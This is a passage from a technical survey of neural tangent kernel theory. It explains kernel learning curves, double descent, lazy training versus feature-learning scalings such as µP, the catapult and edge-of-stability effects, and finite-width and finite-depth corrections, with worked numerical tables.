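These are impressive results for a formula with no fitted constants. On real images, however, the researchers had to compute the eigenfunctions and the coefficients cᵢ from a large labelled sample, which in Bordelon and colleagues' MNIST test included the test images. They were therefore using full knowledge of the task to explain a learning curve, which is easier than forecasting one. With a positive ridge penalty, the test error can be estimated without that knowledge, because the theory also predicts that the training error is (ρ/κ)² times the test error. Simon and colleagues note that other groups have derived estimators of the test error that use only training data.

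### Double descent and harmless overfitting

More data usually helps, but with noisy labels the error can rise to a peak before it falls again, which is one form of double descent. For example, for the kernel with 100 equal eigenvalues, n < 100 examples and no ridge, E₀ is 1/(1 − n/100), which grows without limit as n approaches 100. At n = 100 there are as many examples as unknown coefficients, so the exact fit is unique and has to reproduce all the noise. The table applies Canatar and colleagues' formulas to a target of variance 1 with noise of variance 0.1. It gives the error against the true function, excluding the noise in the test labels.

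| Examples n | Error, no ridge | Error, ridge nρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 75 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 90 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| 99 | 9.91 | 0.27 |
| 110 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The ridge removes the peak. Canatar and colleagues show that in this model, if k(x, x) averages 1, the best value of nρ equals the noise variance at every n.

The more familiar form of double descent varies the size of the model instead of the dataset. Lavie and colleagues fit noisy samples with the first p Legendre polynomials, ordered by degree. The test error peaked when p equaled n, the number of samples, and then fell again. Any large p well above the peak worked, but below the peak p had to be chosen carefully to get good results. In both forms, the cause is a sharp drop in the eigenvalues around the nth, which leaves the kernel with almost exactly n functions to fit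 n labels.

An infinitely wide network's kernel has infinitely many eigenfunctions, but its eigenvalues can still drop in steps. On a high-dimensional sphere they drop between each degree and the next, so Canatar and colleagues predict up to one peak in test error per degree. While the kernel is learning one degree, the higher-degree parts of the target act as noise, so a peak can appear even when the labels have no noise.

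The higher eigenvalues themselves have the opposite effect. In the equation for κ, eigenfunctions with λᵢ far below κ contribute about (Σ λᵢ)/κ, which has the same form as the ridge term nρ/κ. A long tail of small eigenvalues therefore regularises the fit even when ρ is zero. For ReLU networks, Canatar and colleagues found that the NTK's eigenvalues fall more slowly with degree as depth increases, so this regularisation is stronger at low degrees in deeper networks.

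This explains how an exact fit to noisy labels can be harmless. The kernel spreads the noise over very many eigenfunctions, each with a tiny learnability, so the prediction changes a lot at the training points and very little elsewhere. Lavie and colleagues distinguish benign overfitting, which adds almost no error, from tempered overfitting, which clearly adds error but leaves the prediction roughly right, and catastrophic overfitting, which ruins the prediction. In the formula, E₀ tends to 1 in the benign case, to a larger constant in the tempered case and to infinity in the catastrophic case.

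Power-law spectra, which Simon and colleagues describe as common in practice, are in the middle category. If λᵢ is proportional to i^(−b), the sums give an E₀ that tends to b. With b = 1.5 and noise of variance 0.1, the test error on noisy labels levels off at 0.15, compared with a best possible value of 0.10.

### Assumptions about the data, and recent progress

The theory covers only the squared loss and assumes that training and test inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. The conservation law is exact, but the rest of the derivation treats the values φᵢ(x) at a random input as independent Gaussian variables, which they are not. For example, if x is a single Gaussian number, then x and (x² − 1)/√2 are uncorrelated, but the first determines the second. The experiments suggest that this approximation often does little harm, but they don't establish when it is safe. *The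 Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) still describes Bordelon and colleagues' formulas as approximate, and the general problem of estimating test error as open.

Misiakiewicz and Saeed made much of this rigorous in 2024 by proving that the test error concentrates around a deterministic value at finite n if the kernel's lower and higher eigenfunctions satisfy certain concentration conditions. These conditions still need checking for each kind of data. *Learning between the peaks* (2026) checks them for inputs whose variance follows a power law across directions, which is closer to real data than an even spread over a sphere. *The φ Curve* (2025) proves related finite-sample results for the norm of a linear ridge regression solution, under a condition weaker than a power-law spectrum.

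Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, approximate the kernel's eigenfunctions instead of computing them from a huge Gram matrix. They use Hermite polynomials, the orthogonal polynomials for Gaussian data, taken along the principal directions of the inputs. Each polynomial's eigenvalue is the product of the variances of the directions it uses, counted with repetition, times a coefficient that depends only on its degree. For the kernel exp(x · x′), all these coefficients are 1. A quadratic function of a direction with variance 0.5 then has an eigenvalue of 0.25, while a linear function of a direction with variance 0.01 has an eigenvalue of 0.01. The kernel learns the quadratic function first, so degree alone doesn't determine the order of learning.

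Karkada and colleagues used this approximation to predict learning curves from the covariance of the inputs and a polynomial decomposition of the target. They did so for CIFAR-5m (a larger, synthetic relative of CIFAR-10), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and ImageNet. They proved the approximation only for Gaussian data in two limiting cases, and otherwise present it as a claim to test on each dataset. It applies to rotation-invariant kernels, which include the NTK of a fully connected network but not that of a convolutional one. On real tasks, estimating the target's decomposition still requires labels.

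*Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that doesn't assume a fixed kernel. The bound on the average gap between test and training error is of order √(D/n), where D is an effective dimension computed from the network's gradients and the curvature of the loss at the end of training. For a linear model, D is the sum of (μⱼ/(μⱼ + ρ))², where the μⱼ are the Gram matrix's eigenvalues divided by n. This has the same form as the sum Σ Lᵢ² in E₀, with ρ in place of κ. The theorem requires a ridge penalty tuned to n, a non-degenerate local minimum and predictions that respond smoothly to changes in the labels. It measures error on fresh labels at the same inputs, so it doesn't directly cover new inputs. Because D depends on the trained weights, we can compute it only after training, whereas the label-alignment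 bound needs only the training data.

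## Is it width that keeps the kernel fixed, or the scale of the weights and the learning rate?

The kernel stays nearly constant if the weights can fit the labels before they have moved far enough to change the gradients much. Whether they can depends on the scale of the output, the scale of the initial weights and the learning rate, and width affects the kernel through these. The theorems so far assume a very wide network to prove that the kernel is nearly constant, but a model with only two weights can also have an almost constant kernel, and the kernel of an infinitely wide network can change a lot.

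### Multiplying the output by a large factor

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018), Chizat, Oyallon and Bach showed that almost any smooth model follows its linearisation if we multiply its output by a large enough factor α and keep its initial output near zero. They called this lazy training.

Suppose the model has to correct an error of size R, its gradient has length G, and its second derivatives have size H. The weights must move a distance of about R/G. This changes the gradient by about HR/G, which as a fraction of its length is

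HR/G².

Multiplying the output by α multiplies both G and H by α, so the fraction falls as 1/α. The initial output must be near zero, because α multiplies it too and R would otherwise grow with α. We can make it zero by subtracting the initial output, or by training the difference between two identical copies of the network.

The two-weight model f(x) = α(w₁w₂ − 1)x shows how this works without any width. It starts at the weights (1, 1), where its output is zero, and is trained to output 1 at x = 1. Gradient flow keeps the two weights equal and stops when w₁w₂ = 1 + 1/α. The kernel at x = 1 is α²(w₁² + w₂²), so it grows by a fraction 1/α.

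| Output factor α | Final value of each weight | Growth of the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.414 | 100% |
| 10 | 1.049 | 10% |
| 100 | 1.005 | 1% |

Chizat and colleagues proved that, over any fixed training time, the model's outputs differ from those of its linearisation by order 1/α. They divide the loss by α² because the kernel, and therefore the training speed, grows as α². For the squared loss, the difference in outputs stays this small for all time if the initial Gram matrix has only positive eigenvalues. A model with too few weights to fit every label also converges when α is large, but perhaps only to a local minimum.

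In a ReLU network with L layers of weights and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^L. Large initial weights therefore have the same effect as a large α, again as long as the initial output stays small.

This also explains what width does in the NTK theorems. A two-layer network with the factor 1/√m is √m times the average over its m units, so √m acts as an α that grows with width. The initial output still stays of order 1 because the units' random contributions mostly cancel.

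### Does lazy training work well?

Chizat and colleagues trained VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with values of α from 1 to 10⁷. Test accuracy dropped as α grew and then levelled off. They also widened VGG-11 and a residual network seven- or eightfold, to give the linearised versions a better chance of performing well.

| Network | Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
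|---|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11 | Standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11 | Linearised (α = 10⁷) | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet | Standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet | Linearised (α = 10⁷) | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The linearised networks did worse than an earlier method with fixed random features, which had reached 84.2%. Their training accuracy was also low, even though they had more than enough weights to fit the data. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning: some eigenvalues of the Gram matrix were so small that training hardly progressed along the corresponding directions. The gap in test accuracy therefore reflects slow optimisation as well as any disadvantage of fixed features, and a better-conditioned architecture might narrow it.

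Their experiments on synthetic data separate the two more clearly. A network with three hidden units labelled the 100-dimensional inputs. With the factor 1/√m, the trained network generalised poorly as its width increased, whereas with 1/m its test error stayed close to zero.

### A model where the initial scale selects the solution

In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) solved a model for every initial scale of its weights. The model is a linear predictor, f(x) = Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ, whose coefficients are differences of squares, βᵢ = pᵢ² − qᵢ². Gradient flow trains the weights pᵢ and qᵢ, which all start at the same value s, so every coefficient starts at zero.

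The gradient with respect to pᵢ is 2pᵢxᵢ, so pᵢ grows or shrinks in proportion to its current size, and qᵢ does the reverse. The product pᵢqᵢ therefore stays at s², and the coefficients always have the form

βᵢ = 2s² sinh(uᵢ), where u is a weighted sum of the training inputs.

If s is large, the uᵢ stay small. Since sinh(u) ≈ u for small u, β is then approximately a weighted sum of the training inputs, which is the form of the exact fit with the smallest Σβᵢ². This is the kernel regime, and the kernel is 8s² x · x′. If s is small, the uᵢ must become large, and sinh grows exponentially, so small differences between the uᵢ become large differences between the coefficients. As s approaches 0, training finds the exact fit with the smallest Σ|βᵢ|, which is not the norm of any kernel. This fit tends to be sparse, meaning that most of its coefficients are zero.

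Take a single training example, x = (2, 1) with label 2. The model can use either feature or both.

| Initial weights s | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.01 |

This happens because the model learns a feature faster as it comes to use that feature more. In the kernel, feature i has a weight of 4(pᵢ² + qᵢ²), which starts at 8s². For s = 0.1, training raises this weight from 0.08 to 3.8 for the larger feature, but only to 0.39 for the other.

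When only a few of d features matter, the number of examples needed grows as log d for the sparse solution and as d for the least-squares-norm solution. But reaching the sparse limit can require extremely small initial weights. With x = (1, 0.9) and label 1, β₂ is roughly s^0.2, so bringing it down to 0.01 takes s ≈ 10⁻¹⁰. Training from such small weights is also very slow, because the gradient approaches zero as the weights do. Woodworth and colleagues proved that models with cubes or higher powers, which behave like deeper networks, approach the sparse limit much sooner. In their experiments, the standard initial scales for deep non-linear networks were at the edge of the kernel regime.

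They also separated the effect of width from that of scale. In a model that multiplies two random matrices with inner dimension m, random cancellation makes the initial output smaller than the internal scale by a factor of √m. For a family of these models, they proved that the behaviour depends on σ√m, where σ is the initial size of the output. If σ√m grows without bound, the kernel stays fixed even if σ shrinks to zero. If σ√m goes to zero, the model approaches the sparse limit, however wide it is.

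### Infinitely wide networks that learn features

The simplest infinitely wide network whose features change uses the mean-field scaling,

f(x) = (1/m) Σⱼ aⱼ σ(wⱼ · x),

with a learning rate multiplied by m. Each unit's gradient is of order 1/m, so the larger learning rate moves each unit by order 1. As m grows, the network becomes a continuous distribution of units, and a partial differential equation describes how training moves this distribution.

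Under the 1/√m scaling, the share of active units in the earlier ReLU network of width one million fell by only 0.0004 as it fitted a single label. Under the mean-field scaling, the active units with aⱼ = +1 must move up by about 3.2 times the initial spread to fit the label. By then almost all the units with aⱼ = −1 have moved down and switched off, so the active share falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Among wide networks, this fall doesn't depend on width, so making the network wider doesn't keep the kernel fixed under this scaling.

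Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, classified the scalings available to deep networks. They let the multiplier and initial size of each layer's weights, and the learning rate, be any powers of the width. They discard scalings under which training blows up or the output never changes. For the rest, they proved that one of two things happens as the width goes to infinity:

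- The activations in the last hidden layer change by order 1, so the network learns features.
- The output follows gradient descent with a fixed kernel.

These activations change by order m^(−r), where r is computed from the chosen powers, and the result depends on r. The NTK parameterisation has r = ½ and the mean-field scaling has r = 0. Any r above zero gives a fixed kernel, so no scaling in this family has a limit in which the kernel changes while the features stay fixed. The theorem covers SGD for a fixed number of steps, with tanh or a smooth approximation to ReLU. Some condition on the activation function is necessary, because a linear two-layer network with only its first layer trained can have changing features and a fixed kernel.

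The initial output is zero in every feature-learning limit. Pretraining is useless in every fixed-kernel limit when a new task replaces the output layer, because the similarities between hidden activations are still those of a random network. Yang and Hu call this a "fatal weakness" of NTK theory as a model of practical networks. They computed a feature-learning limit for Word2Vec, which learns vectors for words from text, and for learning to recognise handwritten characters from a few examples. On both tasks the limit outperformed the NTK and finite networks, and the finite networks came closer to it as they got wider. But the classification concerns limits and doesn't show which one an ordinary network of a given width is closer to.

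### The maximal update parameterisation

Yang and Hu also found the scaling that lets every layer change as much as possible without diverging, and called it the maximal update parameterisation, or µP. For SGD, the table compares the typical size of the initial weights and their effective learning rate under µP and the NTK parameterisation, leaving out constants.

| Layer | NTK: initial size | NTK: learning rate | µP: initial size | µP: learning rate |
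|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 1 | 1 | m |
| Hidden | 1/√m | 1/m | 1/√m | 1 |
| Output | 1/√m | 1/m | 1/m | 1/m |

The hidden layers show why these powers of m work. When a hidden unit sums over m inputs, random terms mostly cancel while training updates add up, as in the two-layer network. Random weights therefore need size 1/√m to give a sum of order 1, but updates of size 1/m are enough to change that sum by order 1. Under µP, the gradient for each hidden weight has size 1/m, because it passes through output weights of that size, so a learning rate of order 1 gives updates of the required size. Under the NTK parameterisation, the gradient has size 1/√m and the learning rate is 1/m, so the updates have size 1/m^1.5 and change each hidden unit by only 1/√m.

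The standard parameterisation, the default in common software, uses the same initial sizes as the NTK parameterisation but one learning rate for all layers. Yang and Hu showed that this rate must shrink as 1/m to prevent a blow-up. With that scaling, the kernel is again fixed in the limit. On CIFAR-10, the largest usable learning rate fell as 1/m for standard networks with two hidden layers but stayed constant under µP.

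µP therefore has a practical use. If training behaves similarly at every width, engineers can find a good learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one, where each trial is expensive. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) developed this into a method for tuning large networks, known as hyperparameter transfer. The existence of a limit makes such transfer plausible, but doesn't guarantee that a particular small model is wide enough to be a good guide.

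Later work extended the classification to other optimisers and to depth. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) proved a similar dichotomy for adaptive methods such as Adam, where the alternative to feature learning is a non-linear version of the kernel regime in which pretraining is still useless. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (Yao, Wu and Gao, 2025) studied residual networks in which each layer's contribution is multiplied by 1/√L. Yang had proved that the correlation between forward and backward signals can usually be ignored when computing the limiting NTK. Yao and colleagues show that this correlation persists at infinite width when features change. Its effect per layer is only of order 1/L², compared with 1/L for the main updates, so it becomes negligible in very deep networks. They regard the correlation as a main reason why feature learning still lacks guarantees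 comparable to those for fixed kernels.

### Regularising networks that learn features

With a fixed kernel, gradient flow finds the weights closest to the initial ones that fit the training data exactly. Adding a very weak penalty on the squared distance from the initial weights therefore doesn't change the solution. Whittle, Vaidhyanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks*, proved that when features change, the penalty still affects the final weights even in the limit as its strength goes to zero.

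The model y = w₁w₂x, trained to output 1 at x = 1, is a simple example. Every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 1 has zero loss. Starting from (1, 0), gradient flow keeps w₁² − w₂² at 1 and ends at (1.27, 0.79). The nearest exact fit to (1, 0) is (1.38, 0.72), and a weak penalty on the distance from the starting weights slowly moves the weights there after they fit the label. Ordinary weight decay, which penalises the distance from zero, moves them to (1, 1) instead. All three solutions give the same function in this model, but in a larger network they can give different predictions on new inputs. The weaker the penalty, the longer this drift takes, so a run that stops soon after fitting the data may hardly show it.

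Whittle and colleagues argue that the bias does most damage to pretrained networks, whose initial weights contain useful information. Their theoretical remedy is to measure distance along the curved surface of weights that gradient flow follows, but this requires too much computation for large networks. Their practical substitute, arc ridge, penalises the squared length of the path the weights have travelled. It is equivalent to early stopping under exact gradient flow. They report the predicted advantages in transfer-learning experiments on images and text. The proofs assume smooth activations and a Gram matrix whose eigenvalues stay well above zero during training.

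### Large learning rates and the catapult effect

For a fixed kernel, gradient descent with the squared loss diverges if the learning rate η exceeds 2/λ, where λ is the kernel's largest eigenvalue. Real networks can often train at higher rates. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, explained this with a linear network, f = (u · v)/√m, where u and v each contain m weights. With one example, x = 1 with label 0, the kernel is the single number λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/m, and each step of gradient descent gives exactly

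f → (1 − ηλ + η²f²/m) f, and λ → λ + (ηf²/m)(ηλ − 4).

If m goes to infinity and f stays of order 1, the terms with 1/m disappear and the kernel is constant, so f diverges when ηλ is above 2. At finite width, if ηλ is between 2 and 4, f grows only until f² is comparable to m. The update to λ is negative in this range, and it is now large enough to shrink the kernel until ηλ falls below 2. Then f converges to the label. Lewkowycz and colleagues called this the catapult effect.

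The table shows the values the two equations give for m = 1,000 and η = 1.5, starting from f = 1 and λ = 2. The stability limit 2/η is 1.33.

| Step | Output f | Loss f²/2 | Kernel λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 14.1 | 99 | 1.87 |
| 5 | −19.2 | 185 | 1.52 |
| 6 | 8.6 | 37 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 0.17 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

The number of steps needed to reach this point grows with the width m, but only in proportion to log m. The catapult effect therefore doesn't contradict the infinite-width theorems, which hold the number of steps fixed as the width goes to infinity.

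Lewkowycz and colleagues found the same pattern in fully connected, convolutional and residual networks trained with the squared loss. The transition occurred at a learning rate close to 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the largest eigenvalue at initialisation. ReLU networks could train at rates up to about 12/λ₀, compared with 4/λ₀ in the linear model. The kernel can settle again after the catapult. In one experiment, a linearisation taken at step 10 had the same accuracy as the full network for rates up to about 4/λ₀.

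For a fixed number of steps, the best test accuracy always came from learning rates above 2/λ₀. This comparison favours high rates, because a low rate leaves the network less trained. When Lewkowycz and colleagues kept η times the number of steps constant and lowered the rate at the end, a wide residual network still did best above 2/λ₀. For a simpler convolutional network, accuracy was flat across rates and had no relation to the kernel's largest eigenvalue. High learning rates change the kernel, but the evidence that this improves generalisation is mixed.

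### Curvature and the edge of stability

The threshold 2/η also applies to the curvature of the loss, meaning the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian. For the squared loss the two are closely related, because the Hessian is

JᵀJ + Σᵢ rᵢ ∇²f(xᵢ),

where J contains the training gradients, rᵢ is the error on example i and ∇²f(xᵢ) is the matrix of second derivatives of the output. The matrix JᵀJ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as the Gram matrix K = JJᵀ: if JJᵀv = λv, then multiplying by Jᵀ gives JᵀJ(Jᵀv) = λ(Jᵀv). The remaining term shrinks as the errors do. In the two-weight model y = w₁w₂x with label 1, the curvature at the weights (0.5, 0.5) is 0.75 and the kernel is 0.5. At the solution (1, 1), both are 2. If the loss is an average over n examples, we divide the Gram matrix's eigenvalues by n.

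In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured the curvature during gradient descent on the full training set. It tended to rise until it reached 2/η and then hovered at or just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. This happened in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and a transformer, with both squared and cross-entropy loss. When they cut the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through, the curvature started rising again and stopped near the new limit of 300.

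When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with a close approximation to gradient flow, the curvature rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. Keeping the curvature below the threshold throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps. With a learning rate of 0.16, which puts the threshold at 12.5, training took 329 steps. Cohen and colleagues found that the rise comes mainly from the gradients' inner products, and so from the NTK. Under cross-entropy, the curvature often falls late in training because the loss flattens as predictions become confident, but the NTK's largest eigenvalue keeps rising.

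The curvature rose less in wider networks, as the NTK theorems predict, and more in deeper networks and on larger datasets. With SGD, the curvature doesn't settle at a fixed value, but larger learning rates and smaller batches still keep it lower.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that training at the edge may be a series of small catapults. Once the curvature passes 2/η, the weights oscillate more and more widely along the steepest direction until the oscillation lowers the curvature again. They could not explain why the curvature rises. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, proved for a simple function that gradient descent converges to a point with curvature just below 2/η. *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) studies the problem using bifurcation theory, which describes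 how a system's behaviour changes abruptly when a parameter crosses a threshold. Convergence proofs that require the loss to fall at every step don't apply at the edge, however wide the network is.

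## How large are the departures at finite width and depth, and are transformers different?

Under the NTK parameterisation, a network of fixed depth approaches its fixed-kernel limit as its width m grows. Real networks have finite width, and engineers often increase depth along with width. How far the kernel departs from its limit depends on the width, the depth L and the length of training.

### Corrections of order 1/m

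The chain rule gives the rate at which training changes the output, and it also gives the rate at which training changes the kernel. For the squared loss under gradient flow,

dΘ(x, x′)/dt = −Σᵢ T₃(x, x′, xᵢ) rᵢ, where T₃(x, x′, x″) = ∇Θ(x, x′) · ∇f(x″)

and rᵢ is the error on example i. The third-order kernel T₃ measures how much a training step on x″ changes the NTK between x and x′. It changes during training too, at a rate set by a fourth-order kernel T₄ = ∇T₃ · ∇f, and so on without end. Dyer and Gur-Ari (2019), in *Asymptotics of Wide Networks from Feynman Diagrams*, and Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, derived these equations at about the same time. They are exact at any width if the activation is smooth.

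The linear network f = (u · v)/√m, which Lewkowycz and colleagues used to explain the catapult effect, has a hierarchy we can write down in full. With the single input x = 1,

Θ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/m, T₃ = 4f/m, T₄ = 4Θ/m, T₅ = 16f/m².

The output and the NTK are of order 1, the next two kernels are of order 1/m, and the fifth is of order 1/m². Suppose training starts from f = 0 and Θ = 2, with a label of 1. Solving the equations exactly gives a final kernel of √(4 + 4/m). Treating T₄ as constant and using the fixed-kernel solution for the errors gives 2 + 1/m.

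| Width m | Final kernel, first correction | Final kernel, exact | Random spread of the initial kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 2.828 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2.100 | 2.098 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 2.010 | 2.010 | 0.20 |

The correction is accurate even at a width of 10. The last column is the standard deviation of the kernel across random starts, 2/√m. This is much larger than the change during training, as Lee and colleagues also found in deeper networks. Dyer and Gur-Ari's correction starts from the network's own initial kernels, so it doesn't need to account for this randomness.

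For general networks, Dyer and Gur-Ari found the powers of m with a counting rule. The rule applies to a product of outputs and their derivatives, averaged over random initial weights, with the derivatives summed in matching pairs. Factors that share a pair belong to the same group. With F factors in E even-sized and D odd-sized groups, the average is at most of order m^(E + D/2 − F/2). The NTK is one group of two factors, so its average is of order 1. Its rate of change involves T₃ multiplied by an output, which has four factors in groups of three and one, so the power is 1 − 2 = −1. The rate of change of T₄ has six factors in groups of five and one, so the power is 1 − 3 = −2. We can therefore drop T₅ and everything above it when calculating the kernel to order 1/m.

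The rule is a conjecture, though Dyer and Gur-Ari proved it for linear networks, for ReLU networks with all inputs equal, and for smooth networks with one hidden layer. They also measured the average behind the kernel's rate of change in networks with three hidden layers and widths from 128 to 8,192. The fitted powers of m were −0.98 for linear units, −1.03 for ReLU and −1.01 for tanh. The rule gives only the power of m, so we can't use it to work out how wide a particular network has to be.

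### What truncating the hierarchy assumes

Huang and Yau proved similar bounds for fully connected networks of any fixed depth. They assume that the activation is smooth, which excludes ReLU, and that any small group of training inputs is linearly independent. Ignoring logarithms, the kernel's rate of change at time t is at most of order (1 + t)/m. This bound grows with t because T₃ starts at order 1/m and T₄ can keep increasing it. A width of order (n/λ)³ is therefore enough for the training error to decay exponentially, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the initial Gram matrix. For n = 1,000 and λ = 0.01, that width is 10¹⁵, compared with 10²⁶ in Du and colleagues' original theorem for two-layer ReLU networks.

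An infinite list of equations can't be solved directly, so Huang and Yau truncate it by freezing the kernel of order p at its initial value. With p = 2, this is ordinary NTK theory. With p = 4, the NTK and T₃ both change, while T₄ stays fixed. In the linear network above, p = 3 would be no better than p = 2, because T₃ starts at zero and all the change in the NTK comes from T₄. Their truncation theorem assumes p is even.

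The error that truncation causes in the NTK is at most about

(1 + t) tᵖ⁻¹ / m^(p/2),

leaving out constants and a factor close to 1. At width 10,000 and time 10, this is 0.011 for p = 2 and 0.00011 for p = 4. At width 100 and the same time, it is 1.1 for both. Each increase of p by two multiplies the bound by t²/m, so higher orders help only while t is well below √m. Truncation therefore assumes that training finishes before the higher kernels have had time to build up. The theorem also limits t to order √(λm/n), so the description holds for less time when the dataset is large or contains near-duplicates.

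In the truncated equations, the NTK changes in response to the training errors, so it depends on the data. But the initial kernels T₃ and T₄ are properties of a random network, and the theory treats the change in the NTK as a small correction. It also treats the depth L as a constant, so it doesn't show its effect.

### Depth divided by width

In a deep ReLU network, random variation builds up from layer to layer. With the standard initial scale for ReLU, a layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by an average over its m units. Each unit contributes 2z² to this average if it is active and 0 if it is not, where z is a standard Gaussian. That contribution has mean 1 and variance 5, so the layer's factor has mean 1 and variance 5/m. The factors multiply across layers, and the mean square of their product is

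(1 + 5/m)^L ≈ e^(5L/m).

A larger width makes each factor less random, but more layers mean more factors, and the result depends on the ratio L/m.

Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the kernel of a fully connected ReLU network fluctuates in this way. The mean square of Θ(x, x), divided by the square of its mean, lies between two constant multiples of e^(5L/m). Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, found the exact value when L and m grow together. With ρ = L/m and a fixed input dimension, it is

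(e^(5ρ)/2ρ) × (1 − (1 − e^(−4ρ))/4ρ).

They used the standard parameterisation, but when all hidden layers have equal width, changing the parameterisation only rescales the weights' contribution to the kernel, so the relative spread of that contribution stays the same. The table gives the formula's results for four networks.

| Layers L | Width m | L/m | Mean square ÷ squared mean | Standard deviation, as a share of the mean |
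|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.004 | 6% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.04 | 19% |
| 50 | 500 | 0.1 | 1.45 | 67% |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 56 | 740% |

Any random start gives nearly the same kernel in the shallow, wide network. In the deep, narrow one, a few starts give enormous kernels and most give kernels far below the average, so the infinite-width kernel is a poor guide to a particular network. Seleznova and Kutyniok's simulations at widths of 100, 200 and 500 agreed with their formulas.

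The kernel's movement also depends on depth. Hanin and Nica showed that for one gradient step on a single example, the average relative change in Θ(x, x) is proportional to the learning rate and to

(L²/(m d)) × e^(5L/m),

up to constants, where d is the input dimension. With d = 100, this is about 0.0001 for the 10-layer network of width 10,000 and about 150 for the 100-layer network of width 100. At fixed depth it falls as 1/m, in agreement with Dyer and Gur-Ari. If L and m go to infinity at a fixed ratio, the kernel stays random, and it also moves by a finite amount as long as d grows no faster than L. Jacot and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this limit, because it holds the depth fixed.

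Hanin and Nica's result covers only the kernel between an input and itself, and only the first training step. They also note that training is unstable unless L/m is fairly small, and conjecture that there is a useful middle range, with L/m small but not zero, where a network is stable enough to train but its kernel can still adapt to the data. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, 2021) develops this idea into an effective theory, an approximation that keeps only the leading terms in a small quantity, here L/m. The theory starts from the infinite-width network, and its first correction includes the changes in the kernel that T₃ and T₄ describe.

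Neither of two obvious remedies works well. Multiplying the output by a large factor, as Chizat and colleagues did, can stop the kernel from moving, but it scales the kernel's mean and standard deviation equally, so the kernel is just as random. With smaller initial weights, Seleznova and Kutyniok proved that the kernel becomes deterministic and its change in the first step vanishes, even when L and m grow together. However, gradients shrink exponentially as they pass backwards through such a network, and the kernel between different inputs approaches the kernel of an input with itself. The entries of the Gram matrix are then nearly identical, so all but one of its eigenvalues are close to zero and the network learns differences between inputs very slowly.

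### Very deep residual networks

Residual connections are a better remedy. Yao and colleagues multiply each layer's contribution by 1/√L, so each layer changes the squared length of the signal by a random factor whose variance is of order 1/(Lm) instead of 1/m. Over L layers the variance adds up to order 1/m, which no longer grows with depth.

Yao and colleagues proved that at initialisation the network, with width m and depth L, approaches a limiting random process in which a continuous variable replaces the layer number. The mean-square error is of order 1/m + 1/L, so width and depth contribute separate errors, and the limit is the same whichever grows first. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the error followed the same pattern after 30 passes through the training data.

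In this limit, the network learns features and its kernel changes during training. Yao and colleagues proved that the training dynamics converge as depth grows, under non-degeneracy assumptions and with only one weight matrix in each residual block. They also trained networks of width 128 in which the backward pass used independently drawn initial weights but received the same updates as the forward pass. With the 1/√L factor, the loss curves soon became almost identical to those of normal training as layers were added, but without the factor they did not.

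### At what width do NTK predictions begin to hold?

Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi (2023), in *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks*, tested several predictions directly, using the NTK parameterisation in most of their experiments. One concerns natural gradient descent, a method that uses information about curvature to take better steps. Earlier theory guarantees fast convergence under two conditions:

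- The smallest eigenvalue λ_min of the initial Gram matrix is positive.
- The matrix of training gradients changes by at most √λ_min/6 anywhere within a distance 3‖r(0)‖/√λ_min of the initial weights, where r(0) is the vector of initial errors.

The simplest test used a two-layer ReLU network with 16 training points in two dimensions. The smallest eigenvalue rose sharply at a width of about 500, but the gradients still changed too much at a width of 10 million. The theory guarantees only that this change shrinks as m^(−1/6), where m is the width, so halving the bound requires a network 64 times as wide. Networks with three and five layers also met the eigenvalue condition at a width of about 500 but failed the condition on gradient change. A 10-layer convolutional network trained on 400 CIFAR-10 images missed the limit by many orders of magnitude, and by more when the training set was larger.

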